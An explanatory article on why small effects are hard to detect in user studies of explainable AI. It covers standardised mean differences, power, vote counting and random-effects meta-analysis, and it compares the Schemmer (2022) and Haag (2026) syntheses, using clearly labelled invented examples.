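# Small effects and statistical power in user studies of explainable AI

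## What explanation experiments compare, and the statistics they use

Explainable AI (XAI) is a family of methods that show people why an AI model gave a particular output. Many accurate models are black boxes. A model may combine the votes of a hundred decision trees or pass its input through millions of numerical weights, and nobody can find the reason for one prediction by inspecting them. One hope behind XAI is that seeing a reason will help people judge when to accept the model's advice and when to overrule it, and so make better decisions.

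Researchers test whether explanations improve people's decisions by running user studies, in which some people decide with explanations and others without. An explanation nearly always comes with advice, and the advice may account for most of the improvement, so researchers need a comparison that separates the two effects. People also differ a great deal in how well they decide, which can hide a small benefit. Whether a study can detect that benefit depends on its statistical power, the probability that it gives a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists.

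### A loan decision with explanations

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked participants to accept or reject loan applications based on eleven attributes. Most participants also saw a model's prediction for each application, and some of these saw an explanation of the prediction. If the model recommended rejecting someone with a modest income who wanted a large loan, for example, the explanation could take several forms.

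A feature-attribution explanation shows how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. Cau and Spano used SHAP, which calculates these contributions with a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Participants saw a bar chart, with purple bars for attributes that pushed towards rejection and green for those that pushed towards acceptance. The chart for the applicant above might show a long purple bar for the size of the loan and a short green one for a clean credit history.

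Example-based explanations show similar cases instead. In the same experiment, they showed the three applications in the model's training data closest to the current one, with the model's prediction for each and the differing values highlighted. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have recommended acceptance if the applicant had asked for a third less.

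Other studies show participants an "anchor", an if-then rule under which the model almost always gives the same prediction. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, groups anchors with counterfactuals because an anchor describes the changes that leave a prediction as it is. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written in prose by a large language model.

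### Three conditions, and the model on its own

In all these experiments, the person makes the final decision. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), the usual outcome is the percentage of decisions that people get right. A complete experiment measures this percentage in three conditions, which have no standard names in the literature. The table lists plain names for them alongside those used by Haag and by an earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). The accuracies in the last column are invented.

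| Condition | What participants see | Haag | Schemmer and colleagues | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | The application | No decision support | Human performance | 60% |
| AI assistance | The application and the model's prediction | AI-based decision support | AI-assisted performance | 70% |
| Explained AI assistance | The application, the prediction and an explanation | XAI-based decision support | XAI-assisted performance | 71% |

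Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, with each participant working in only one condition. When researchers assign people to conditions at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

Comparing AI assistance with the unaided condition measures the effect of the advice, which is 10 percentage points in the invented example. Comparing explained AI assistance with AI assistance measures what the explanation adds to the advice. This is the added effect of explanations, and it is 1 point in the example. Comparing explained AI assistance with the unaided condition measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation, which is 11 points.

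The package comparison suits a bank that must choose between installing the whole system and installing nothing. But it cannot isolate the effect of the explanation, as Haag also points out, because it adds the advice and the explanation at the same time. Of the 11 points, 10 come from the advice and 1 from the explanation, and a study with no AI-assistance group cannot separate them. It could even miss harm. If the explanations misled people and lowered accuracy from 70% to 67%, the explained group would still beat the unaided group by 7 points, and the explanations would appear to have helped.

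*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average difference in people's accuracy with and without it. This difference isolates the explanation's effect only if everything else on the screen stays the same. In Cau and Spano's study, the AI-assistance group saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its accuracy on test data, and the explanation groups saw all of this plus the explanation. If only the explanation groups had seen the confidence score, either the score or the explanation could have caused a gain in accuracy.

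Standalone AI is the model's own performance with no person involved. It is a benchmark for testing whether a person and the model together do better than the model alone. This is a separate question from whether explanations help, because people could do better with explained AI assistance than with AI assistance that lacks explanations, and still do worse than the model alone.

The benchmark has to come from the cases that participants judged. Cau and Spano's model was right on about 83% of its test data, but they deliberately picked cases on which it often failed, so participants in the main session saw it get only five of eight cases right (62.5%). Comparing those participants with the 83% figure would make them look far worse than they were. Alufaisan and colleagues drew a new random set of 50 cases for each participant and compared the participant's accuracy with the model's on the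 same set.

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while behaviour changes. An explanation that makes people follow the model more often will raise their accuracy where the model is right and lower it where the model is wrong, and these changes may cancel out in the average. Following the model's wrong advice is called overreliance.

### From percentage points to standard deviations

Each participant in the invented experiment has a score, the percentage of loan decisions they got right, and the table gives the mean score of each group. The mean difference between groups is the simplest measure of an effect, but it doesn't show how much individuals vary. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their mean. In this example, the SD is 10 points in every group. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of unaided participants will score between 50% and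 70%.

Dividing the mean difference by the SD gives the standardised mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / SD

The standardized effect of explained AI assistance, compared with no assistance, is (71 − 60) / 10 = 1.1. The standardized effect of adding the explanation is (71 − 70) / 10 = 0.1. If we drew one person at random from each group, the person with explained AI assistance would outscore the unaided person about 78% of the time, but would outscore the person with unexplained AI assistance only about 53% of the time. With no effect, either figure would be 50%.

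Experiments use different tasks and scales, so researchers use the SMD to put the results into a common unit. But the SMD depends on the spread as well as on the benefit. With an SD of 5 points, the same one-point gain would be an SMD of 0.2.

Many papers call the SMD Cohen's *d*. Small samples tend to overstate it slightly, and Hedges' *g* corrects for this. The usual correction multiplies *d* by 1 − 3/(4*m* − 1), where *m* is the total number of participants minus two. This shrinks the estimate by about 4% with 10 people per group and by less than 1% with 50.

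The psychologist Jacob Cohen also supplied the usual labels for these values: 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They were a convenience for planning studies, and the abstract of *A power primer* (1992) calls them conventional values. *Meaningful Associations Redux* stresses that the labels are guidelines that ignore context. The values also differ by field, and *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites work on social psychology that puts small, medium and large at 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65.

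Researchers also sometimes apply the labels from one effect-size scale to another. Cau and Spano described *d* = 0.25 as a medium effect when planning their sample. That is close to a small effect on Cohen's scale for *d*, whereas 0.25 is the medium value for a different index, *f*, which is half of *d* for two equal groups.

More importantly, an effect's label doesn't determine whether it is worth having. The invented explanation has an effect size of 0.1, which is below "small". But for a bank that makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy means a thousand more correct decisions. That may be worthwhile if the explanation takes almost no money or time to display, but it may not be if the explanation adds a minute to every decision.

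### Standard errors, p-values and power

So far the example has treated the group means as if they were exact. A real study sees only a sample of people, and another sample would give somewhat different means. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary over repetitions of the same study. For one group's mean it is the SD divided by the square root of the number of people. With 50 people per condition that is 10/√50, or about 1.4 points. A difference between two means inherits the uncertainty of both, so its standard error is larger:

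10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 points

If the study observed exactly the invented means, the estimated added effect of the explanation would be 1 point, with a standard error of 2.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The interval is −3 to 5 points for the explanation and 7 to 15 points for the whole package. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals made this way would contain the true effect, but this doesn't mean that either of these particular intervals has a 95% probability of containing it.

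The p-value is usually calculated under the null hypothesis that the true effect is zero. It is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one, if that hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. It is below one in a million for the whole package and about 0.62 for the explanation. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading p as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also give the probability that it is.

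A significance test can produce a false positive, which is a significant result when there is no effect, or a false negative, which is a non-significant result when there is one. A cut-off of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% of the studies in which the true effect is zero. Power is one minus the false-negative rate, and it depends on the size of the effect, the number of participants and the cut-off.

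The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* tabulates power for two groups of 50. Power is 99.9% for an SMD of 1.0, about 70% for 0.5, and about 8% for 0.1, the size of the explanation effect in the invented example. An experiment of this size would therefore almost certainly detect the benefit of the package, but it would have about a 92% chance of missing the benefit of the explanation. Detecting the explanation's benefit reliably would take far more than 50 participants per group.

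### Why a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect

The explanation may have made a difference even though p is 0.62. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 5 (−0.3 to 0.5 in SMD terms), so the data are compatible with harm, no effect, or benefit. The estimate, a gain of 1 point, fits the data best. A true gain of 2 points fits exactly as well as no gain, since both are 1 point from the estimate.

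If the explanation has no effect, 95% of such studies will produce non-significant results. If its true effect is 0.1, as in this invented example, about 92% will, so a non-significant result is hardly evidence for one possibility over the other. A significant result is not much more informative at this sample size, because about 8% of studies will produce one if the effect is real (their statistical power) and 5% will if it is not.

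Treating a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect is an old mistake. Cohen (1990) recalled a friend who ran a study with 20 people per group, which gave it a power of only 0.33 to detect a medium-sized effect. The friend found nothing significant and used the result to reject an important branch of psychoanalytic theory. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, include the same mistake among their examples of poor reporting, with a hypothetical author who concludes "had no effect" from p = 0.16. Their better version reports an equivalence test, which tests whether the effect lies inside a stated range around zero.

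In experiments with three conditions, it is a mistake to infer that explanations help because only explained AI assistance differs significantly from no assistance. Suppose AI assistance beats the unaided group by 3.5 points and explained AI assistance beats it by 4.5, again with a standard error of 2. The p-values are about 0.08 and 0.03, so only the second gain is significant at the 0.05 level. But the two assisted groups differ by a single point, and the p-value for that difference is still 0.62. Only a direct comparison of these two groups tests the effect of the explanation.

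The same care applies when reading several studies together. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power to detect it, there is still about one chance in three that one study will be significant and the other not, which a reader could easily mistake for a conflict. Counting non-significant results can be just as misleading. Five studies with p = 0.10 would each count as a failure, but a standard method of combining them gives an overall p-value of 0.01.

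## Pooling experiments to estimate how much explanations add

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on AI assistance with explanations, and the results conflict. Reviewers can combine them by counting how many experiments found a benefit or by averaging the effect sizes. Counting takes less work, but it is very unreliable when the effects and the experiments are both small.

### Why counting significant results misleads

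*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) screened 5,850 articles and kept 45 studies in which at least 30 clinicians made decisions with AI advice. Thirteen of the 45 tested whether explanations changed how well the clinicians performed. Five found that performance improved, two found that performance got worse and six found no effect. The review counted as an explanation anything that a study described as explaining, supporting or clarifying the AI's advice.

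The share of studies that found a benefit, a bit less than half, may understate how often explanations work, because "no effect" in a tally like this usually means only that a difference was not significant. Suppose explanations had the same benefit everywhere, an SMD of 0.2. The median study in the review had 86 participants. Split into two equal groups, a study of that size would have about 15% power to detect the benefit. Thirteen such studies would yield about two significant results, and a reader would conclude that explanations usually fail even though they had helped in all thirteen.

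The real tally has more significant results than that, and they go in both directions, so a single small effect shared by every study probably doesn't fully explain it. The true effects may differ between studies. Some studies may have had more power than their number of participants suggests, and journals may prefer significant results. The tally isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities because it doesn't include the size of each effect or how precisely it was estimated.

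Statisticians call this method vote counting. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of a standard handbook for medical reviewers, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) call it "unacceptable" when the votes depend on statistical significance. They describe two studies with identical estimates, only one of which is large enough for its result to be significant. A vote count would record that study as a success and the other as a failure.

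McKenzie and Brennan cite a proof by Hedges and Vevea that the power of a vote count tends towards zero as studies accumulate, unless the studies are large and the effects at least moderate. For example, if a vote count requires a majority of studies to be significant and each study has 15% power, the chance of a majority is about 3% with five studies and less than 0.1% with fifteen. The chance keeps falling because the share of significant results settles near 15% as the number of studies grows.

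McKenzie and Brennan accept counting how many estimates favour the treatment, regardless of significance. This method doesn't penalise studies for being small, but it doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and it gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 2,000.

### How to pool the effects instead

A meta-analysis averages the effect estimates from different experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The reviewer first has to choose one comparison and use it for every experiment. To estimate how much explanations add, the reviewer compares AI assistance with and without explanations. An experiment that compares people who get explained AI assistance only with unaided people can't contribute to this estimate.

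The reviewer then records the mean score, SD and number of people for each group in each paper. Papers often report a standard error instead of an SD, which the reviewer can convert to an SD by multiplying it by the square root of the group size. It's worth checking which of the two a paper's error bars show. With 50 people in a group, the standard error is about a seventh of the SD, so mistaking it for the SD would turn an SMD of 0.1 into 0.7.

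The two groups' SDs are first combined into one:

SD = √[((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Dividing the mean difference by this SD and applying the small-sample correction gives Hedges' *g*. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is approximately

v = (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + g²/(2(n₁ + n₂))

The second term hardly matters when effects are small, so the precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on how many people were in each group.

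Many explanation experiments test several kinds of explanation against a single AI-assistance group. If the reviewer enters that group in full for each comparison, the same people count two or three times and the pooled estimate looks more precise than it is. The reviewer can instead split the group between the comparisons. With two explanations and 60 people in the AI-assistance group, each comparison gets 30 people and keeps the full group's mean and SD. Cochrane, the medical-evidence organisation that publishes the handbook, calls splitting only a partial fix, because the two comparisons still depend on the same people. It recommends merging the explanation groups into one. Splitting, however, keeps different explanations apart, so a reviewer can compare them later.

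Here are three invented studies in which every group has an SD of 10 points. Studies A and B each tested one explanation. Study C tested two explanations and compared both with the same AI-assistance group of 60 participants.

| Comparison | AI assistance: mean (people) | Explained AI assistance: mean (people) | *g* | v | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 70% (40) | 75% (40) | 0.50 | 0.052 | 21% |
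| Study B | 72% (100) | 71% (100) | −0.10 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Study C, feature attribution | 68% (30) | 70% (60) | 0.20 | 0.050 | 22% |
| Study C, similar examples | 68% (30) | 69% (60) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 22% |

A vote count would score one success and three failures, since only study A is significant.

The simplest way to average the four effects is to weight each by 1/v. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that this choice makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. Study B would get 46% of the weight, and the average would be 0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.28.

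However, that interval rests on the assumption that the true effect is the same in every study, and there is little reason to believe this of explanation experiments. They use different tasks, models, explanations and people. A random-effects model assumes instead that the true effects are spread around an average. The variance of that spread is called tau-squared (τ²), and the weight of each comparison becomes

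w = 1/(v + τ²)

The reviewer has to estimate τ² from the results. The oldest common method, by DerSimonian and Laird, starts by measuring how far the results scatter around the simple average:

Q = sum of (g − average)²/v

Here Q is 5.21. If the true effects were all equal, Q would average 3, the number of comparisons minus one. The excess of 2.21 is a sign of real variation. Dividing it by a constant, 75.7, gives τ² = 0.029. The constant is the sum of the original 1/v weights minus the ratio of the sum of their squares to their sum. If Q had been below 3, the method would have set τ² to zero.

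With the new weights, the pooled estimate is

sum of (w × g) / sum of w = 7.86/57.9 = 0.14

and its standard error is 1/√57.9, or 0.13. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.39.

The average rose from 0.10 to 0.14 because adding the same τ² to every variance makes the weights more equal. Study B, the largest and the only one with a negative result, fell from 46% of the weight to 35%. Deeks and colleagues regard this as a drawback when small studies show systematically larger effects than big ones, because a random-effects model gives the small studies more weight.

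The interval is also a little too narrow. Viechtbauer (2016) points out that the standard error formula treats τ² as known, although it is an estimate. A correction by Hartung and Knapp rescales the standard error according to the scatter of the results and uses a larger multiplier than 1.96 when there are few comparisons. With four comparisons, the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval widens to between −0.27 and 0.54. With dozens, the multiplier is close to 2. Deeks and colleagues warn that the corrected interval can be too wide when there are only two or three studies.

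Splitting the shared group still leaves study C with too much weight in this example. Its two rows together get 44% of the weight with 180 participants, while study B gets 35% with 200. This happens because the random-effects formula treats each row as a separate study. Merging study C's two explanation groups before pooling lowers its weight to 36%. The pooled estimate is still 0.14, so the extra weight does no harm here, but it could if one study had tested six explanations and got an odd result.

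The pooled estimate from a random-effects model is an average over different true effects, so the effect of any one explanation may differ from it.

### What the two syntheses found

Schemmer and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of this kind. They searched the Scopus database in February 2022 and found 393 records. After applying their eligibility criteria and following citations, they had 33 articles. Only nine of these reported enough information about experiments that scored classification tasks by accuracy and assigned different people to each condition.

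Eleven comparisons, with 999 observations, tested what explanations add to AI assistance. The pooled effect was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30 and p = 0.53. Six of the eleven estimates favoured explanations. The largest, 1.36, came from a diabetes experiment by van der Waa and colleagues. It compared 15 people who saw example-based explanations with a control group counted at half its size, as 8 people, and received about 4% of the weight in the pooled estimate.

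Explained AI assistance did much better when compared with no help at all. Across 33 comparisons and 5,083 participants, the pooled effect was 0.59, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.79.

Schemmer and colleagues counted a model's confidence score as a kind of explanation. In the comparison with the most weight in their estimate of 0.07, the explanation was the model's certainty. That comparison came from an experiment on dog breeds by Fügener and colleagues, which supplied 312 of the 999 observations. The estimate is therefore only partly relevant to whether SHAP charts or counterfactuals help.

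Haag, by contrast, counted confidence scores as part of ordinary AI assistance. His 2026 meta-analysis is also much larger. He searched Scopus, Web of Science and EBSCOhost and found 1,015 records, or 786 after removing duplicates. He and an assistant screened them independently, read 221 in full, and then followed citations backwards and forwards from the 67 that looked relevant. Ten reports from the databases and 17 from the citation search met all the criteria. The large number found through citations suggests that the field's vocabulary is inconsistent.

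To be included, a report had to meet nine conditions:

- It tested feature attributions, counterfactuals (including anchors) or example-based explanations.
- It described an experiment on people's behaviour.
- It measured their performance.
- It had a control group with AI assistance or no help.
- Different people worked in the different conditions.
- The outcome was a decision that was objectively right or wrong, or results that Haag could convert to that form.
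- The SD was available from the report, its data, another meta-analysis or the authors.
- Participants saw the explanation during the task.
- They made the decision themselves and were not just guessing what the model would predict.

The 27 reports contained 33 studies and 131 groups of participants. Haag computed Hedges' *g* for each comparison, split shared control groups, and pooled the results with a random-effects model and the Hartung-Knapp correction.

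AI assistance with explanations had a pooled effect of 0.52 compared with no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), based on 38 comparisons and about 4,589 participants. Its effect compared with AI assistance without explanations was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.16, p = 0.02), based on 68 comparisons and 7,706 participants.

If individual scores have an SD of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about five points in accuracy, and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of a little under one. The true effects vary between studies, and Haag's ratings of study quality suggest that even 0.09 may be slightly too high.

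An effect of this size would be almost impossible to detect by counting significant results. The 68 comparisons average about 113 participants each. If every comparison had exactly that many participants and a true effect of 0.09, about five of the 68 would be significant on average.

### Why one result is significant and the other is not

Schemmer and colleagues estimated the effect of explanations at 0.07, and Haag estimated it at 0.09. Despite these similar estimates, Schemmer and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they found "no effect" of explanations beyond the AI's predictions, while Haag concluded that explanations improve performance modestly.

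The two syntheses differ mainly in precision, with a standard error of about 0.11 in 2022 and 0.04 in 2026. Haag had nearly eight times as many participants, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so we would expect an interval roughly a third as wide. If Schemmer and colleagues had found an effect of exactly 0.09, their p-value would still have been about 0.4. Their interval contains all of Haag's, along with effects three times as large and some moderate harms. So "no effect" was too strong a reading of the 2022 result.

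*The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) is an earlier version of the meta-analysis, presented at a workshop and based on a search in January 2023.

| Synthesis | Articles | Explained AI assistance vs no help | Explained AI assistance vs AI assistance | p for the added effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.53 |
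| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) | 0.074 |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

The workshop version pooled 16 studies and the journal version pooled 33, but the estimated added effect was 0.09 in both. The conclusion changed from "no detectable effect" to a small improvement because the lower end of the interval moved from −0.01 to 0.01. The evidence changed much less than the two conclusions suggest, and a few more null results could make the interval include zero again.

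However, the agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. The 2026 version extends the 2024 one, and both versions share some articles with Schemmer and colleagues and take SDs from them where the original papers did not report any. If those articles share a bias, all three estimates will have it. The syntheses also treat confidence scores differently, so they don't measure quite the same thing. In some of Haag's comparisons, the explanation has to improve on a prediction that already comes with a confidence score. That is arguably a harder test, and a more realistic one for a designer who could easily show the score.

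### Why the effect of the advice is not 0.52 minus 0.09

Subtracting Haag's 0.09 from his 0.52 doesn't give a valid estimate of the effect of AI advice alone, because the two averages don't come from the same set of experiments. The 0.52, for AI assistance with explanations, comes from experiments with an unaided group. The 0.09, for adding explanations, comes from experiments with a group that had AI assistance without them. Many experiments have only one of these groups. For example, Bauer and colleagues' experiment on lending decisions had no unaided group, so it is included in the 0.09 average but not in the 0.52.

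Schemmer and colleagues list every group in their 2022 synthesis, so the mismatch is easy to measure. Their average of 0.59 uses 33 comparisons, 26 of which come from three articles that contribute nothing to their average of 0.07. Only the other seven comparisons appear in both averages.

This can mislead. Suppose that in one set of experiments the model is far better than people, so explained AI assistance beats no help by 0.9. In another set, the model is no better than people. Its advice adds nothing, and the explanation adds 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 from 0.9 gives 0.8 for the advice. That is wrong for the second set, where the advice adds nothing, and right for the first only if explanations also add 0.1 there.

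Another problem is that the two SMDs use different SDs, even within one experiment. In the dog-breed experiment, the SD of people's accuracy was 17.2 points without help and 9.8 with AI assistance. People who follow the same advice end up with more similar scores. As a result, a gain of one percentage point counts as 0.07 SDs in the comparison with unaided people and 0.10 in the comparison with AI assistance.

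A better way to separate out what explanations add is to use only experiments with all three conditions and keep the results in percentage points. Schemmer and colleagues list data for five such experiments. Alufaisan and colleagues ran two, on income and reoffending, Buçinca and colleagues ran one on meals, and Carton and colleagues ran one on toxic comments. The last row is the dog-breed experiment, in which the explanation was a confidence score.

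| Task | Unaided | AI assistance | Explained AI assistance | Added by advice | Added by explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat content of meals | 46.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| Income | 64.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Reoffending | 63.7% | 63.9% | 60.0% | 0.2 | −3.9 |
| Toxic comments | 54.4% | 52.5% | 52.3% | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Dog breeds | 68.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 11.8 | 0.2 |

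The simple averages are 7.5 points for the advice and 1.0 for the explanation. Five experiments are far too few for good estimates, and a proper analysis would weight them. But the averages do compare like with like, and they are consistent with the larger syntheses, in which most of the benefit comes from the advice. They also hide differences between the experiments. On toxic comments, the advice itself didn't help, so an explanation had no benefit to add to.

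### What the inclusion rules leave out

Haag's estimate of 0.09 applies to the accuracy of right-or-wrong decisions made while the explanation is on the screen, by people who worked in only one condition. He excluded 208 reports that had met his first three criteria. The most common reason, in 82 cases, was the lack of a suitable control group, so those reports could not have been used to estimate what explanations add. Some of the other exclusions removed evidence that might have changed the estimate.

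Haag excluded 47 reports because they used a within-subject design, in which the same people work in several conditions. He worried that people carry over what they have learned. Someone who judges 20 loan applications with explanations may notice that the size of the loan matters a lot, and may then do better on the next 20 without explanations. The comparison would then understate the effect of the explanations. But within-subject experiments are much better at detecting small effects, because comparing each person with themselves removes stable differences in skill. They can be pooled with other experiments if the original analysis took the pairing into account, as Deeks and colleagues note for crossover trials in medicine. Excluding them makes the remaining studies easier to compare, but may well discard some of the most precise results in the field.

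Another 37 reports had no objective right-or-wrong outcome. In some tasks, people instead estimate a number, such as the price of a house, and are scored by how far off they are. Haag's own 2023 experiment on anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first number one sees, used a task like this. Numerical estimates can show small changes in judgement that yes-or-no decisions can't. If an explanation moves someone's estimate of a default risk from 30% to 40%, but they approve loans below 50%, their decision stays the same. Explanations could therefore affect estimates more than decisions, but they could just as easily affect them less, and we can't find out which by pooling only binary decisions.

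Haag also excluded 19 reports in which people did not see explanations during the task. In some of these, the explanation came afterwards and was meant to help with later cases. For example, a trainee radiologist might look at the model's highlighted regions after each scan and gradually learn where to look. The benefit would appear weeks later, perhaps on scans read without AI, so the pooled effect of 0.09 would not include it. That figure also doesn't measure any time that explanations save or any change in how confident people are in their decisions, because Haag pooled only accuracy.

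## Checking how far the pooled estimate can be trusted

Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09 has a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The interval is reliable only if the experiments were unbiased and measured the same thing, and the reviewer found a fair selection of them. It also describes only the average effect. Someone adding explanations to a particular system needs to know how far the effect there could be from that average.

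### How much the true effect varies between settings

The variance of the true effects, τ², is easier to interpret if we take its square root, τ, because this standard deviation is in the same unit as the effects. In the four invented comparisons pooled earlier, τ² was 0.029, so τ is 0.17. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.14, about two thirds of them lie between −0.03 and 0.31.

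Many papers report I² instead. It is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what sampling error would produce:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here *k* is the number of comparisons and Q is the measure of scatter used to estimate τ². For the four invented comparisons, I² is (5.21 − 3)/5.21, or 42%.

Because I² is a proportion, it depends on how precise the experiments are. Suppose the benefit of explanations varies equally in three collections of experiments, with a τ of 0.19 in each. I² will be about 15% if each comparison has 20 participants, about 50% with 113 and about 90% with 1,000. Ferreira, Câmara and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta‐Analysis*, therefore warn against judging consistency by I² alone, and add that even an I² of 0% doesn't show that the true effects are equal. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* advises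 authors to stop labelling I² as low, medium or high. Haag calls his I² of 50% "moderate", but a designer can't learn from that label whether explanations do harm in some settings.

A prediction interval does address that question. It estimates the range in which the true effect of a comparable new study would fall:

average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, and *t* is a multiplier that Ferreira and colleagues take from a *t* distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom. More experiments shrink SE towards zero but do not shrink τ, so even with unlimited data the interval extends about two τ on either side of the average.

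Schemmer and colleagues pooled eleven comparisons and found an average effect of 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.115 and a τ² of 0.074. With a multiplier of 2.26, the formula reproduces their published prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74. If individual scores have an SD of 10 percentage points, that interval runs from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven. So an average near zero is compatible with explanations that help a lot in one setting and do substantial harm in another. The average benefit of explained AI assistance over no help was much larger, but its prediction interval, from −0.54 to 1.71, also included harm.

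Much of this width comes from uncertainty about τ². Its 95% interval in the eleven comparisons runs from 0.01 to 0.54, so τ could be as small as 0.1 or as large as 0.7. The data can't rule out that explanations cause serious harm in some settings, but they don't show such harm either.

The text of Haag's article gives I² but neither τ² nor a prediction interval. What follows is a rough reconstruction, not a result that he published. Suppose that each of his 68 comparisons had the average number of participants, 113, in two equal groups. The sampling variance of each would be about 4/113, or 0.035. An I² of 50% means that τ² is as large as the sampling variance, so τ² would also be 0.035 and τ would be 0.19. With a standard error of 0.038 for the average, the interval is

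0.09 ± 2.00 × √(0.035 + 0.0014) = −0.29 to 0.47

This estimate could easily be off, because the real comparisons differ in size and splitting the control groups left many of them with groups of unequal size. Starting from the width of his confidence interval instead gives a τ of 0.22 and a prediction interval from −0.35 to 0.53. On the first set of figures, and assuming that effects follow a bell curve, explanations would lower accuracy in nearly a third of settings and raise it by more than 0.2 SDs in a little over a quarter. The average effect is therefore known fairly precisely but is a poor guide to the effect in any one system.

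### Whether a few results drive the average

A leave-one-out analysis repeats the meta-analysis with each study removed in turn. In Haag's data, the added effect stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, so no single result dominates the estimate. However, a range this narrow was almost certain with so many comparisons. Each has about 1.5% of the weight on average, so removing a typical one would change the estimate by 0.01 only if its effect were roughly 0.7 SDs from the average.

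The check reveals more in a small synthesis. Schemmer and colleagues list the results of their eleven comparisons, and dropping one at a time and pooling the rest gives estimates from 0.01 to 0.14. Their 2022 estimate of 0.07 falls to 0.01 without the small diabetes experiment with example-based explanations, so most of it depended on a couple of dozen people.

Leaving out one result at a time can't detect a bias that many results share. It can also miss the influence of an article that contributed several comparisons. Wang and Yin, for example, tested four explanation methods on each of two tasks. If each step drops only one comparison, most of their data stays in the analysis.

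Haag also looked for outliers using standardised residuals, which measure how far each result lies from the average relative to the scatter expected under the model. Five of the 68 results had residuals beyond ±2. Without them, the pooled effect was 0.10 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.16) and I² fell from 50% to 15%. Haag concludes that most of the variability came from a few influential conditions rather than widespread inconsistency.

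The first result is reassuring because it shows that the average doesn't depend on extreme values. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the tails makes the remaining results more uniform. About 5% of any bell curve lies more than two SDs from its centre, so about three of 68 ordinary results would count as outliers. If the results followed a bell curve with an I² of 50%, removing everything beyond two SDs would by itself reduce I² to about 35%. The actual fall was larger, so the data may include a few truly unusual results.

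Whether removing the five extreme results explains the heterogeneity or hides it depends on why they were extreme. If they all came from experiments with a programming error, or from tasks on which the model was usually wrong, that would be an explanation, and a reviewer could have given it without looking at the results. Haag suggests only that they "likely" reflect contextual differences between studies. If so, they are real examples of explanations working unusually well or badly, which a designer would want to know about. Under the same rough assumptions as before, removing them shrinks the prediction interval, the range of effects a designer would expect, from between −0.29 and 0.47 to between −0.07 and 0.27. The narrower interval seems to rule out serious harm, but only because the analysis excluded the most extreme cases.

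In the comparison of explained AI assistance with no help, by contrast, dropping three outliers lowered the pooled effect from 0.52 to 0.40 but barely changed I² (86% to 84%). The variation here is spread throughout the experiments, and the size of the average depends more on the extreme results.

### Whether weaker experiments report larger effects

Pooling reduces random error, but if many experiments are biased in the same direction, the average will be too. Reviewers therefore rate how each experiment was run. Haag used RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials, which covers five possible sources of bias:

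- how the researchers assigned people to groups
- departures from the planned treatment
- missing outcome data
- how the researchers measured the outcome
- selective reporting of results

For each of the five sources of bias, the reviewer answers factual questions, such as whether the order of allocation was random. An algorithm turns the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, then combines the five ratings into one for the whole study.

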